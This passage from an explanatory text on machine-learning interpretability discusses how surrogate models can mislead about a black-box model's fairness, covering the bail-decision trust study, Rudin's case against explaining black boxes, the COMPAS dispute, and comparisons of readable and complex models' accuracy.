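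An auditor who has the company's decisions can also simply count the teacher's approvals in each group. In the bank example, this gives 60% and 10% without a surrogate. If the surrogate shows a different gap, that doesn't prove anyone acted dishonestly, since good-faith choices can also produce the difference. But counting is a better way than any surrogate to tell whether the bank treats the groups differently.

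Aïvodji and colleagues suggest another check, which is to estimate how widely fairness varies among all surrogates of a given fidelity. If those with 95% fidelity range from very fair to very unfair, the fairness of any one of them is weak evidence about the teacher. The range was wider on the income data than on the reoffending data. The width of the range measures the risk of being misled, but it doesn't show which surrogates are misleading.

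A similar problem affects counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a person to get another decision. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a fictional lender who tells a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. The lender does not mention that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't tell such selective explanations from ordinary ones, because honest explanations of the same decision vary so much. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard procedures and reproducible explanations over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A company could apply this to a surrogate by committing to its form, training data and random seed before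 anyone has seen the results.

### What people believe

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading surrogates deceive people. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should or should not use. They agreed unanimously that it should not use race or gender, and most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

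The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students most wanted it to use. The model was a readable set of rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out what they thought of it. Other students saw one of three surrogates and did not know how the model itself worked. All 41 students in this part of the study said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

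| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with the two wanted facts but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a difference as large as 9% versus 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons confirmed that they mainly looked for race and gender. The study included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently did not help much.

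The students could not have used fidelity to tell that they were being misled, since the surrogate that misled the most people had higher fidelity than the one without any of the four facts. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead. If two features always have the same value, a surrogate can use the acceptable feature where the teacher uses the forbidden one, and their outputs will always match.

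Six other students could explore the model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and interactive exploration helps only those who already suspect what the problem is.

Explanations may increase trust even when nobody tries to deceive. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who saw explanations from a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues based their simulation on a beer-review experiment in which people with LIME explanations made the right decision about 93% of the time when the model was right and 65% when it was wrong.

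### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS dispute

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use surrogates to justify decisions such as those about parole or medical treatment. A surrogate can't match its teacher perfectly, she reasons, because then it could replace the teacher. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. People who don't know which ones are wrong can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. She recommends deploying a model that people can read instead of a black box.

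Withholding the explanation whenever the two models disagree would deal with that tenth of cases. Rudin's more important point is that in the other nine-tenths, a surrogate can give the same output as the teacher while using completely different features. Comparing outputs on ordinary cases will not reveal this.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that ProPublica had only shown that its own model depended on race.

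A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 8 at age 20 and 2 at ages 30 and 40. In the data, group A consists of people aged 20 and 40 in equal numbers, and everyone in group B is 30. A linear surrogate can reproduce every score exactly:

score = 11 − 0.3 × age + 3 (for members of group A)

The surrogate has perfect fidelity and seems to prove that belonging to group A adds three points, even though the real score doesn't depend on group. The real score curves with age and the surrogate is a straight line, so the group term makes up the difference. One extra query, for a 30-year-old in group A, would expose the mistake, because the surrogate predicts 5 and the real score is 2. But outsiders could not query COMPAS this way.

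*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) presents evidence that the COMPAS score depends nonlinearly on age. The COMPAS documentation describes the score as a linear function of age. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which belong to people with almost nothing on their criminal records, should form a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, they formed a curve. The analysis assumes that each input adds separately to the score, and its description of the formula remains a conjecture, but the evidence is enough to undermine the claim that COMPAS uses race directly.

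It does not show that COMPAS is fair, because a model can ignore race and still treat racial groups very differently when it uses age and criminal history, which are related to race. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on reoffending data without race, the rates of positive predictions still differed by about 22 percentage points between the two groups. ProPublica's surrogate could not establish why the COMPAS scores differed, but researchers can measure the difference without a surrogate.

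People in both the bail study and the COMPAS case assumed that the teacher used the same features as its surrogate. In the bail study, the surrogate left out race, so students trusted a model that used it. Readers distrusted COMPAS, which may not use race, because its surrogate included it.

Rudin proposes replacing COMPAS with something like a list of three rules learned from the data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest in that period for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can argue about whether a court should do that.

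A readable model would also remove some practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, and a judge can't easily tell whether it mattered. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, which Rudin suspects many judges don't know. With the three rules, a judge could easily see whether an error mattered and whether the rules consider the seriousness of the current crime. But a company can't charge much for three rules that anyone can copy, and Rudin sees this as a major reason courts keep buying black boxes.

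### Whether readable models are accurate enough

Rudin calls the supposed conflict between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. People usually defend black boxes by appealing to this conflict, arguing that black boxes predict better and that a less accurate model also harms people. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms varied by no more than 1% on the same data. Readable results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

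Balagopalan and colleagues weren't trying to settle this question, so the teacher models they trained provide an independent check. The ranking score in the table is the percent chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

| Data | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, neural network | Ranking, logistic regression | Ranking, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
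| Income | 85.3% | 85.8% | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| Bar exam | 78.5% | 88.8% | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| Intensive care | 89.4% | 88.1% | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| Reoffending | 68.5% | 67.5% | 72.5 | 71.8 |

The simpler model ranked people better on three of the four data sets and was almost as good on the fourth. Its poor accuracy on the bar exam is probably due more to the cutoff than to the model, since 95% of students pass and a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be more accurate than both. These results support Rudin, but the neural networks had only one hidden layer, and a logistic regression with 49 inputs, as in the intensive-care data, is not easy to read.

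In other results, readable models trained directly on the data were less accurate than the network. In Eshbaugh's insurance data, which is also a table with meaningful columns, a linear model trained on the true costs reached an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the network. A different readable model, such as a small tree, might have closed that gap, but nobody can assume so in advance. The difference is clearer with images. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, trained without a teacher, misclassified about seven times as many handwritten digits as their network and was hardly readable.

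Whether a simpler model could replace the heart patch's network is an open question until someone tests it. Rudin's strongest claim covers data such as heart rate and the spacing of beats, though not the patch's raw signal. An engineer could train a small decision tree on these measurements, with cardiologists' diagnoses as labels, and compare it with the network on the same new patients. If the tree does not miss more dangerous rhythms or raise more false alarms than the network, there is little reason to keep the network and explain it with a surrogate.

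### Finding faults instead of justifying decisions

Another reply is to accept most of Rudin's criticism but give surrogates a different purpose. An engineer can use one to look for faults in a model before release, then test each suspected fault on the model itself. An incorrect rule then leads to some wasted work rather than someone's loss of liberty. The shortcuts that Trustee helped uncover in network-security models are good evidence that this works, even though some of its rules turned out to be wrong.

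The fairwashing and bail results show a limit to this use. An engineer can test a fault that a surrogate reveals, but a surrogate may also show no fault because it failed to reproduce the one in the model. In the bail study, two surrogates with fidelity above 97% showed no sign that the model used race. Finding nothing wrong in a single surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the model has no fault. Extracting several surrogates and checking fidelity separately for each group makes a fault easier to detect.

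This use also requires access to the teacher. Jacobs and colleagues could alter network traffic and see whether the models' answers changed. ProPublica had COMPAS scores but had no way to submit invented defendants, so it could not test what its linear model suggested. Defendants, patients and loan applicants are usually in the same position. They can't check a surrogate supplied by the company, so for them it is a justification, whatever the company calls it.

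Rudin leaves room for surrogates but suggests calling them summaries of a model's predictions, or trends, instead of explanations. As a summary, ProPublica's linear model would have supported the statement that COMPAS scores tended to be higher for black defendants than a straight-line adjustment for age and criminal record would predict. That is a good reason to investigate COMPAS, but it doesn't describe how the system calculates its scores.
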